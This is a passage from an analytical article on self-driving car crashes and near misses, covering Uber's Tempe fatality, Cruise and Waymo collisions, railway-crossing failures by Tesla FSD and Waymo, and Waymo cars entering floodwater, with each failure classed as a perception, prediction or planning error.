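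After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and begin to slow gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). She died at the scene.

Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began. Police found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. From 43 mph, it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Brakes take a moment to build pressure, so the car would probably have hit her anyway, but far more slowly.

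Removing the one-second delay alone would not have achieved this, because of the jerk limit. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 metres per second squared, and the car had only 1.2 seconds. Without the delay, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, or at a little over 20 mph with the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash.

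The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

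The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down for five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. Visibility was better than it appears in the dashcam footage, which is so dark that the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before the crash. In a police re-enactment at the same time of night, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a stand-in from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

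The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to plan for such inattention, since people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video of the operators. Other contributing factors the NTSB listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

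Uber stopped road testing the next day and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed and could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the braking suppression and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

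Uber then replayed the crash data through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version identified the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began to brake within half a second. But it included all the fixes along with other updates, and it also classified her correctly, so we can't tell from the replay whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough.

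The Tempe crash counts first as a perception failure. The software had the woman's position roughly right, but it misclassified her and, for much of the time, had no estimate of her motion. This led to a prediction error because Uber's software discarded her earlier positions whenever her classification changed. Software that kept those positions could have coped with the changes. Planning also failed, because the software had correctly forecast a collision by 1.2 seconds before impact and still suppressed the brakes. Fixing only the classifier would have left dangerous faults in prediction and planning for the next object that was hard to classify.

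### San Francisco, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was behind a city bus that was pulling out from a stop. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives three conditions for the error that followed. The car had to detect both sections of the bus. The bus then had to move so that its rear section completely hid the front one. It also had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the front disappearing.

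As the bus moved into the car's lane, the software kept an estimate of the bus's hidden front section, assumed that it was still moving forward, and forecast that the rear section would follow. The rear section was visibly slowing, but the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Nobody was hurt. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called it a unique incident for the company's cars. The crash was far less serious than the one that October in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

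The car may have needed to brake only slightly earlier. If the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 6 metres per second squared, another 1.7 metres would have been enough. A car travelling at 20 mph covers that distance in a fifth of a second.

The two sections of the bus are joined, so the front can't be driving away from the rear while the rear is braking. The software kept tracking the front section when it was hidden and used it to forecast the rear section's motion. Both steps were reasonable, but the software apparently failed to use the rear section's slowing to correct its estimate of the front.

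Cruise's account doesn't quite match the one in IEEE Spectrum, which says the software assumed the bus was an ordinary one and rejected correct lidar data. Cruise mentions neither error and says the software had recognised that the bus could bend. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether one account is wrong or each describes a different part of the same fault.

If the software rejected correct data on the position of the rear, perception failed. Cruise describes the error as one of prediction, and this is partly right because the software's forecast for the rear section was wrong. But according to the recall filing, the software had also determined that the bus was still moving forward when it was slowing, which is an error about what the bus was doing at the time. The failure would have been purely one of prediction only if the software had measured the slowing correctly and wrongly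 expected the bus to speed up again. On either account, the crash was at least partly a perception failure.

Cruise updated its whole fleet within two days. It said its tests indicated the error would not recur, but it did not explain what it had changed. The recall covered 300 units of the driving system. A software update on 12 January had introduced the fault, so the cars had been driving with it for ten weeks.

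Cruise also pointed out that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. But the miles driven before 12 January are not evidence about the faulty software. The company's simulations are better evidence that the error was rare, since engineers can vary the speeds and timing around the same event. Cruise reported that such collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, but it did not publish the results.

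### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, towing a pickup truck backwards. The pickup was angled to the right, partly in the next lane. A Waymo taxi coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

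Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Neither taxi had a passenger, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

A trailer normally swings into line behind the vehicle pulling it. This pickup was facing backwards, so the axle that steers was at the back, and the sharply turned wheels on that axle kept pushing the pickup to one side, out of line.

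Waymo attributed the crashes to a wrong forecast of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between the directions of the two trucks. It did not disclose what the forecast was. One possibility is that the software expected the pickup to move in the direction its body was pointing, as vehicles nearly always do. Suppose it was travelling at 10 metres per second with its body at 10° to the road. Its expected sideways speed would be:

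10 × sin 10° = 1.7 metres per second

At that speed, the pickup would move about one lane width sideways in two seconds, leaving the taxi's lane clear. The software could also have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck like an ordinary trailer. Either forecast would have led the planner to plan for a gap that did not open.

In both cases, the forecast should have become less credible as the taxi approached. If the software predicts that the pickup will leave the lane within two seconds, and the pickup is still there two seconds later, the assumption behind the forecast is probably wrong. A system that makes a new forecast several times a second can repeat the same mistake each time unless it checks its earlier forecasts against what happened.

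Of the three crashes, Phoenix comes closest to a pure prediction failure. One crash would be weak evidence of this, but the second collision makes the case much stronger. If the pickup had only a 5% chance of staying in the lane on each encounter, and the encounters were independent, it would have stayed there both times in only one of 400 such pairs. It is much more likely that the software's forecasts were wrong for this type of tow. However, other Waymo taxis may have passed the pickup safely, and Waymo has not published the probabilities its software assigned.

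Even here, the test doesn't give a completely clear answer, because Waymo's account leaves open whether the software knew that the pickup was under tow. If the software classified the pickup as a vehicle driving under its own power, perception failed first, and the forecast was reasonable given that mistake.

The second collision also illustrates a risk of running a fleet, because the second taxi had the same weakness as the first. Another human driver might have made a different mistake, or none. Waymo started rolling out a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo's filing described the remedy only as a new software release, so outsiders can't tell whether it improved the software's predictions for badly towed vehicles or made it better at abandoning forecasts that keep failing.

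### Would it have been enough to avoid occupied space?

In all three crashes, the car hit something that its sensors had detected. This suggests a simple rule that the car should never drive into occupied space, whatever is occupying it. The software wouldn't need to classify the woman as a pedestrian or a bicycle, or predict how an articulated bus bends.

A car that followed the rule literally could not drive in traffic. A car following 15 metres behind a bus at 20 mph will reach the bus's current position in less than two seconds. It can keep going only because its software predicts that the bus will have moved on by then. The rule therefore needs a forecast, but this can be very simple. The software could assume that each object will keep moving as it has been, while allowing for a vehicle ahead to brake hard.

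This version would probably have prevented both Phoenix collisions. The pickup was partly in the taxis' lane and moving along the road. If the software had predicted that the pickup would continue along that path, the taxis would have slowed behind it or changed lanes.

It would probably have prevented the bus crash too, because the rear section was visibly slowing. To allow for hard braking ahead, a car needs a gap of at least:

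gap = v × t + v² / (2a) − u² / (2b)

The first two terms are the car's stopping distance, calculated as for the drawbridge. The last term is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, which has speed u and deceleration b. If both are travelling at 9 metres per second, both brake at 6 metres per second squared and the car takes half a second to respond, the car needs a gap of 4.5 metres. If the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 11 metres. A bus that pulls out may leave a smaller gap, so the car has to slow down until the gap is large enough.

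The rule has to use sensor readings that the software's expectations haven't already altered. If the software had overwritten the measured position of the bus's rear with the position it expected, a rule that used the overwritten position would have failed too.

Whether the rule would have prevented the Tempe crash depends on how it handles movement. A version that considered only where objects are now would not have prevented it. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the woman was outside the car's lane, and the path planned at that point went around her, so it obeyed the rule. A version that also used her recent movement could have predicted the conflict 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was 74 metres away. After a half-second delay, braking at about 3 metres per second squared, less than half of what Uber's limits allowed, would have stopped the car in time.

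Uber had a reason to avoid braking too readily, though. Suppose a lidar makes ten scans a second and one scan in 100,000 contains a false object in the car's path. The car would brake for nothing about once every 2.8 hours. Requiring the object to appear in three scans in a row would eliminate most random errors and delay braking by only a fifth of a second, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. During Uber's one-second suppression, the car travelled almost five times as far. But the three-scan rule would not filter out a cloud of steam, which occupies the space and can persist for many scans. To drive through steam and stop for a person, the software needs some information about what the object is.

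Needless braking can also injure people. NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its cars braked suddenly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of each. Both crashes caused minor injuries. A rule that made cars brake for every uncertain object would probably cause more crashes like these, so how suddenly a car brakes and the traffic behind it also matter.

The rule also responds too late to some hazards. A child standing at the kerb is not in the road and may not be moving, but a careful driver slows down because children sometimes run out. The same driver would not slow down for a lamp post in the same place. Knowing an object's class therefore helps to predict what it will do, even though Uber's software used that information badly. Treating unidentified objects as solid is a sensible safeguard alongside classification, but a poor substitute for it.

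Such a safeguard would still be valuable for stationary objects, which are easy to predict, because better forecasts of how towed vehicles move would not prevent a collision with a closed gate. In May 2024, three months after Waymo filed its recall for the towed pickup, NHTSA asked the company about further incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Several involved clearly visible objects that the agency would expect a competent driver to avoid.

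## Lowered gates at railway crossings

The closest documented parallel to an open drawbridge is a railway crossing with a train coming. A road that is open almost all day closes for a minute or two, and the main evidence of this is a pair of flashing red lights and a thin arm. The car's map shows an open road, as it does at a drawbridge, which biases the car toward driving on.

Unlike an open drawbridge, a railway crossing has an intact road surface, so the software has to detect a train rather than missing ground. A train is one of the largest objects the software will ever track, but it may be behind buildings or hundreds of metres away when the car has to stop. US federal rules normally require the crossing's lights to flash for at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. The arm starts to fall at least three seconds after the lights come on, and it must be level at least five seconds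 before the train arrives. The lights go straight from dark to flashing red, with no yellow phase.

The arm is also only a few metres from the rails, so a car that starts braking when it hits the arm could stop on the track. A drawbridge's warning gate is usually much farther from the span.

Most of the evidence on Tesla's cars comes from dashcam clips that owners posted and from what they told reporters. Nobody has published a log like the one the NTSB obtained for the Tempe crash.

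### Through the gate in West Covina

On 8 March 2026, Laushi Liu posted footage from a Model 3 using FSD near West Covina, east of Los Angeles. Electrek reported that barriers had just come down across the road and that the car drove through them at 23 mph (37 km/h) without appearing to slow. Liu seems to have braked at about the moment of impact. Electrek asked him which version of FSD the car was running but had not heard back when it published.

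The arm was easily big enough to detect. At 23 mph, with the half-second delay and hard braking assumed for the drawbridge, a car needs 14 metres to stop. At that distance, an arm 10 centimetres thick spans 0.4°, or about 14 pixels for a camera with 0.03° per pixel. The car probably also had room to stop for the lights alone, unless a turn or an obstruction had hidden them. The lights flash for at least three seconds before the arm starts to move, and in that time a car at this speed covers at least 31 metres, more than twice the distance it needs to stop.

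The arm was roughly level with the car's front cameras, which may have made its distance harder to judge. Camera software can estimate an object's distance by finding where it meets the road, but a gate arm is supported only by its post, off to one side. An arm level with the camera also stays on the horizon as the car approaches, so in the image it gets thicker without moving up or down.

The lack of any reaction suggests a perception failure that covered both the lights and the arm. It could also have been a planning failure, in which the system recognised the closed gate but gave it too little weight. That seems less likely, because the car would probably have hesitated, as the Tesla Robotaxi in Austin did when it stopped and crept forward before pushing through plastic posts.

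### The Texas car that waited

The following month in Texas, a Tesla stopped at a crossing with the arm down, the lights flashing and a train visible in the distance, its driver, Joshua Brown, told the video agency Storyful. He expected to wait at least a minute, but he said the car then accelerated by itself. He took a full second to react, then pressed the accelerator to the floor, hoping to clear the track. The arm struck the driver's window as the car went through. A simple failure to detect the gate doesn't explain why the car would stop and then accelerate.

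Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* reports that the footage shows FSD active and the car setting off with the barriers down. The train passes less than two seconds after the car has crossed. Electrek reports that Brown, the driver, pressed the accelerator during the crossing, after the car had started to move. The order matters because pressing the accelerator can also make a waiting car set off. The length of the wait and the lack of any warning come from Brown's account.

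If he is right, the system detected a reason to stop, then either stopped detecting it or gave it less weight. The software may have misread the lights. A flashing red on an ordinary US traffic light means the same as a stop sign, so a driver may go once the way is clear. A network that had learned this at road junctions could apply it to a railway crossing, where it would stop, wait for a gap and go. That would be a perception failure, though a subtler one than missing the gate.

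The software could also have lost track of the arm while the car was stopped close to it, which is again a perception failure. It could have wrongly predicted that the gate was about to rise or that the train would arrive later than it did, which would be prediction failures. Finally, it could have perceived and predicted everything correctly and still driven the car forward.

Some evidence from ordinary junctions fits the first explanation. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes crashes in which Teslas entered junctions against a red light, at least some of them apparently after coming to a complete stop. Those junctions had no gate arm to miss. A fault in how the software treats a red light once the car has stopped could explain both these crashes and the Texas case. However, the cases are only similar, and nobody outside Tesla can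 check whether they have the same cause.

Tesla began releasing FSD version 14.3 the day after Brown's incident. In the release notes, Tesla promised better handling of "rare and unusual objects extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path", which several observers took as a reference to crossing arms. But Tesla didn't mention railway gates in the notes, and a day is too short to build and test a response to a crash. If the car in Texas had already stopped for the arm, better detection of hanging objects might not have helped.

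### Slowing for the crossing, and a train on the display

In late August 2026, the car journalist Lei Xing posted a dashcam clip from another crossing. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) reports that the clip shows the car approaching at 9 mph with its "Self-Driving" indicator on, while the signals flash and a train is in view. The car slowed but did not stop, and Xing braked. He told Electrek that the car was running version 14.3.7, then the newest release.

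The car had plenty of room to stop, since it needs only about 3.5 metres at 9 mph. It slowed down, which suggests it had detected something, though it may have slowed only because the ground was uneven, as drivers often do at rails. The most likely failures are therefore that the software detected the crossing but didn't interpret the signal correctly, or that it wrongly predicted when the train would arrive. The horn should have been another clue, since Tesla's driving network also uses audio.

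Xing wrote that the train would have hit him if he hadn't braked. He may well be right, but he braked before anyone could see whether the car would stop by itself. A car that can stop in 3.5 metres could in principle have braked at the last moment. The same uncertainty applies to every near miss in which the driver took over, and only Tesla could replay the scene in simulation to find out what the car would have done.

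A 2022 video from Denver provides rare evidence of what the software had detected. A Model 3 running an early test version of FSD was waiting at a red light to turn left, and when the light turned green, it began to turn across the path of a light-rail train. The driver steered away, and the train's operator sounded the horn. DeMattia (2022) points out in *Watch as Tesla’s Autopilot Almost Steers Model 3 Into Oncoming Train* that the car's display had drawn the train before the turn began.

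The software had therefore detected the train, but the screen shows only an object's type and rough position, and the safety of a left turn depends on the train's speed. The software may have underestimated that speed, which would be a perception failure, or estimated it correctly but wrongly predicted that the train would stop at the junction, which would be a prediction failure. DeMattia suggests that the car may have calculated that it had enough time. If its estimates were correct and it turned with too small a gap, that would be a planning failure. All three explanations fit the video, so it doesn't settle which stage was at fault, even though it let outsiders check what the software had detected.

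### Waymo's cars in Austin and San Diego

Waymo's best-known incident at a crossing happened in Austin on 7 March 2026, a day before Liu posted his video. An empty Waymo taxi stopped between the lowered arm and the track while a train went by. The car was more than 2.5 metres from the track. Waymo said that the lights had just begun to flash, and that the car could not stop before the arm without braking so sharply that it risked being hit from behind, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026).

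The explanation is plausible. At 30 mph, a car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs about 37 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. Braking twice as hard, it needs 22. A car between those distances from the arm when the lights come on must either brake hard or pass the arm, and hard braking can also hurt people, as in the two Zoox crashes with motorcyclists. The car could also have kept going. From 30 metres away at 30 mph, it would have cleared a single track in under four seconds, with the train normally at least 20 seconds away. It would have driven past flashing red lights, but it wouldn't have ended up standing beside a moving train.

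According to Waymo, perception worked and the planner chose a poor compromise. But late perception would have produced the same scene. A car at 30 mph covers 13 metres in a second, so if the software had recognised the lights one second late, it could have been right that the car no longer had room to stop gently. Waymo has not published when the lights came on or when its software registered them.

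How close the car came to the train is also disputed. MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* describes a video in which the train appears to miss the car by inches. Rail vehicles overhang the rails by a little under a metre on each side, so if Waymo measured from the nearest rail, the gap between the train and the car was about 1.6 metres or more, which is still a small margin for a driverless car that has stopped in the wrong place.

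Waymo temporarily stopped its cars from using similar crossings while it reviewed the event and refined the system's response. Its statement uses the plurals "vehicles" and "instances", which suggests that this had happened more than once. The company also said that its cars had crossed railways millions of times and, in BGR's account, had dealt with more than 300 similar crossings without trouble. Even with no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. It would be more useful to know how often the lights had come on just as a car was approaching.

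In November 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped on the trolley tracks at County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego, and the gates came down around it. As a train approached, the taxi reversed out through one of the gates. Nobody was hurt. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) dates this to Monday 16 November, while Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck on San Diego* gives the 17th and says the car had apparently made a wrong turn. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing the local broadcaster CBS8, reports a station security guard's account that two passengers had got out when they saw the gates falling.

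The taxi's serious error was stopping on the rails. Once it was there, breaking the gate arm was the right thing to do. A rule that a car must never touch a lowered gate would have prevented the crash in West Covina, but it would also have kept this taxi on the tracks, so the software has to work out which side of the gate the danger is on.

A careful driver doesn't enter a crossing until there is room on the far side. The Waymo may have done so because of a prediction failure, in which its software wrongly predicted that the traffic ahead would move on. Another possibility is a perception failure, in which the software didn't recognise rails set into the street as a place where the car must not stop. InsideEVs describes an older video in which a Tesla on FSD version 12.3.6 stopped between the rails because of a stop sign just beyond them, apparently without detecting the tracks. The San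 Diego transit agency is investigating why the Waymo stopped where it did. Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about it, so it is unclear whether the car's software or a person in remote assistance decided to reverse.

### The complaints and the federal investigation

These cases are part of a longer series involving Tesla's system. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' May Fail To Stop At Railroad Crossings* reports that in September 2025 NBC News said it had found 40 incidents at railway crossings since June 2023. Most were described in social media posts. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that NBC interviewed six of the drivers, four of whom supplied video, and found seven more videos online. In the worst case, in Pennsylvania, a Tesla drove onto the tracks and a train hit it after everyone had got out.

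Some cases are weaker than others. One of the drivers, Italo Frigoli, said he had to slam on the brakes at flashing red lights in clear weather in Texas. But in a clip NBC filmed itself, the crossing had only just activated and the arms weren't yet halfway down, as Carscoops noted, so the car might still have stopped.

The forty reports show that the problem isn't confined to one crossing or one version of the software, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. This is because people post videos of cars that go through gates but rarely of cars that stop for them, and Tesla hasn't published how many closed crossings its cars have handled correctly. All of these incidents predate FSD version 15.

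NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into about 2.88 million Teslas on 7 October 2025. It began with 58 incidents in which FSD had apparently broken traffic law, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most involved red lights or lanes for oncoming traffic, and none were railway incidents, but NHTSA mentioned railway crossings as another place where the same behaviour might arise.

By December, NHTSA had 80 complaints and reports, and its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) made violations at railway crossings part of the alleged defect. NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline was to include what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. With these records, an investigator could separate most perception failures from planning failures.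 The request does not explicitly cover the software's predictions, such as whether a gate would rise, so a prediction failure might still be hard to identify.

Tesla said it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day. NHTSA extended the original deadline of 19 January several times. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and software changes, and a later memo gave it until 17 April to finish its answers on the individual crashes.

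NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded the investigation since. In March 2026 it upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD handles glare, dust and other poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. That step means the agency has found enough to suggest that a defect may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Electrek seems to have confused the two investigations when it wrote in August that this one was one step short of a formal recall demand. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), from October, lists them separately.

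### Is the driver a sufficient safeguard?

Tesla states on its website that FSD needs a human supervisor, as *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn* (Baio, 2025) points out. On this view, a car that fails to stop for a gate has shown a known limitation, and a driver who lets it go through has failed to supervise it. The near misses give this argument some support, since Xing and most of the drivers in NBC's report braked in time.

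Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal rejected this defence in a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2025). They accepted that Tesla warns its customers to supervise the system, but argued that people would understandably expect something called Full Self-Driving to recognise the flashing lights at a crossing. They also stressed that a collision with a train can kill train passengers and rail workers as well as the people in the car.

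Renaming FSD would not fix the timing problem, though the objection to the name is fair. If FSD normally brakes for a gate at 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 23 mph would start braking about 18 metres before the arm. Until then, a car that is about to brake behaves the same as one that hasn't detected the gate. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes needs 9 of those 18 metres for hard braking, which leaves less than nine-tenths of a second to notice the failure and press the pedal. Brown took a full second to react in Texas. To be safe, the driver has to brake at every closed crossing before the car has done anything wrong, which means driving that stretch manually.

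NHTSA says that the driver remains fully responsible, but it is investigating whether some of FSD's unexpected moves "forestall" supervision. It asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash and what the car had indicated to the driver beforehand. If the screen showed early and reliably that the software had detected the gate, a driver who saw no such sign would have a reason to brake several seconds sooner.

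The Texas case shows that a surprised supervisor also has to choose the right response. If the car pulled away at 3 metres per second squared and Brown had braked hard after one second, it would have stopped a little over 2 metres from where it started, probably at or near the arm and short of the rails. He accelerated instead and got across with less than two seconds to spare. I find it hard to blame him for a decision made in that second, but anyone arguing that drivers will keep the car safe has to account for such decisions.

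Drivers also pay less attention when a system works nearly all the time, as the NTSB found in the Tempe case. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but its manual says this monitoring won't activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to Digital Trends. In December 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said drivers could text while using FSD, depending on the surrounding traffic. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies self-driving car safety, told NBC that it was "just a matter of which driver gets caught at the wrong time", Futurism reports.

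Tesla says that supervised FSD is seven times safer than the average US driver. Even if that is true overall, it doesn't show that the driver and software together are safe at railway crossings, because Tesla doesn't break the figure down by type of incident.

In July 2025, a Tesla Robotaxi tried to cross a railway in Austin as a locomotive approached, and the safety observer on board had to stop it, according to a passenger's account in Fortune (2025). Tesla now runs Robotaxis there without an observer, so the software has to stop for lowered gates by itself.

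## Flooded roads and a boat ramp

Floodwater can close a road without any gate or flashing light. The stored map still shows an ordinary road, and the asphalt is usually still there under the water. The perception system has to detect the water and estimate its depth, and the planner has to decide whether the car should go on.

### Why water is hard to judge

Still water reflects like a mirror at shallow angles. A car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) needs about 36 metres to stop, so it has to assess the water from roughly 40 metres away. At that distance, a camera 1.4 metres above the road views the surface at an angle of only 2°. Water reflects about 80% of the light at this angle, so that part of the image shows mostly sky or buildings. From 5 metres away, the water reflects only about 20% of the light, and the camera can see the bottom if the water is clear, but floodwater rarely is.

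Reflections can lead software to overestimate or underestimate the danger of water on a road. A lamp post reflected in a puddle appears upside down below the road, so software that infers distance from images could mistake a film of water for a deep hole. A deep flood reflecting a plain grey sky can look like smooth wet asphalt.

Water causes the same problem for lidar as the wet road before a drawbridge, because most of each pulse reflects forwards, away from the sensor. Some of that light may hit a wall beyond the water and return by the same route. The lidar calculates positions along a straight line, so it places the wall underground. Ripples and mud send back more light, but much of it comes from the surface or just below. Car radar can't measure the depth either, because its waves penetrate only a fraction of a millimetre into water.

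Heavy rain makes this worse by scattering the laser light. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that the scattering can momentarily confuse a Waymo car. He added that the cars, like human drivers, can struggle to judge how deep a puddle is.

An error of ten centimetres in estimating the water's depth can matter a great deal. Suppose a car weighs 2,200 kilograms, its floor is 15 centimetres above the road and its underside covers 8 square metres. Until water leaks in, every 10 centimetres of water above the floor supports 800 kilograms of the car's weight. In water 30 centimetres deep, the tyres still carry 1,000 kilograms, but at 40 centimetres they carry only 200.

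If the water is flowing across the road, it also pushes the car sideways with a force of roughly:

force = ½ × water density × submerged side area × (speed of the current)²

A current of 2 metres per second would push on the side of a 4.7-metre car with a force of about 1,400 newtons at a depth of 30 centimetres and 2,350 newtons at 40. On a slippery road, the tyres might resist with 40% of the weight they carry, which is 3,900 newtons at 30 centimetres and 800 at 40, so the car would stay in place at 30 centimetres but slide at 40.

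In still water the car would stay put at either depth, although it might stall. So even a perfect depth measurement wouldn't be enough to decide whether to go on, because the decision also depends on how fast the water is moving and whether the road underneath is intact. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement. The car would then face missing road, as at an open drawbridge, as well as floodwater.

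### San Antonio, April 2026

Waymo began operating in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In early April, one of its empty cars became stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). On 20 April, 4.42 inches (112 millimetres) of rain fell at the city's airport. Another empty Waymo entered a flooded road, and the current pulled it away, as KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reported the next day. The car ended up in Salado Creek. Recovering it took days, according to Pope and Salazar's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles after car drives into* (2026). Nobody was hurt in either incident.

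Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers only the second event. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo describes the defect as affecting higher-speed roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, dating back to March 2022.

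Waymo's safety board decided on 24 April to issue the recall. The published filing is dated 6 May, but NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives the date of Waymo's report as 1 May, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) gives 30 April.

By Waymo's account, the software detected the water. Waymo hasn't published the software's estimate of the chance that the water was impassable, which would show whether it also judged the depth correctly. If the estimate was 10%, driving on was a planning failure, for the same reason that a 17% chance of an open drawbridge justifies braking. If the software badly underestimated the depth and put the chance at one in a million, perception failed. The word "potentially" suggests that the software estimated a high enough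 risk to flag, which makes a planning failure more likely. NHTSA's letter makes the event sound more like a perception failure, because its summary of the defect mentions that the car slows but not that it has detected the water.

Waymo gave no cause in the filing, so it is unclear why the defect affected faster roads in particular. Waymo may have made the software less likely to stop there because of the danger from traffic behind, the reason the company gave for not braking harder at the railway crossing in Austin. If so, that risk was real, but driving into a current deep enough to carry off the car was still the worse choice.

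### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain as an interim remedy. It changed its weather controls and maps to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The filing describes no change to what a car does when it encounters water. NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended filing.

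A weather-based restriction works only if the operator knows about the flood before the car reaches it. In Atlanta on 20 May, a sudden downpour trapped an empty Waymo before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A burst water main can also flood a road on a dry day. Waymo didn't answer a question about burst mains from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

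Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's journalists, was riding in another Waymo that afternoon. By her account, it got stuck three times. First, it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. Next, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt and sat there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. Finally, it reached a flooded stretch under a bridge, where other cars were getting through more easily in the left lane. The Waymo took the right lane, which had more water, and got stuck.

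The first of these is worrying because pulling over is a normal fallback, and a car that pulls over without checking for water can create a new hazard. The second looks more like a perception failure than the San Antonio accident does, since a car that had detected the flood would probably have slowed down. Knudsen told WSB-TV that the car hadn't slowed as much as she expected before it hit one of the pools.

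At the bridge, the car had good evidence about the water because it could have compared the traffic in the two lanes. In *creating an all weather driver* (2025), Waymo had described its software as drawing inferences from other road users and adapting to blocked roads and changing surfaces. Here the software either missed the traffic cue or gave it too little weight. Waymo said it would use the event to improve how its cars detect and avoid flash floods. It then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, according to AccuWeather.

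### Puddles in Austin, and the trouble with one threshold

Waymo's cars have also been too cautious about water. The Independent reports that in 2026 a Waymo taxi held up traffic on a busy two-lane road in Austin, apparently because of a puddle that other cars were driving through easily. A second video from the city shows two Waymos driving into a larger puddle and stopping, forcing other drivers to go around them.

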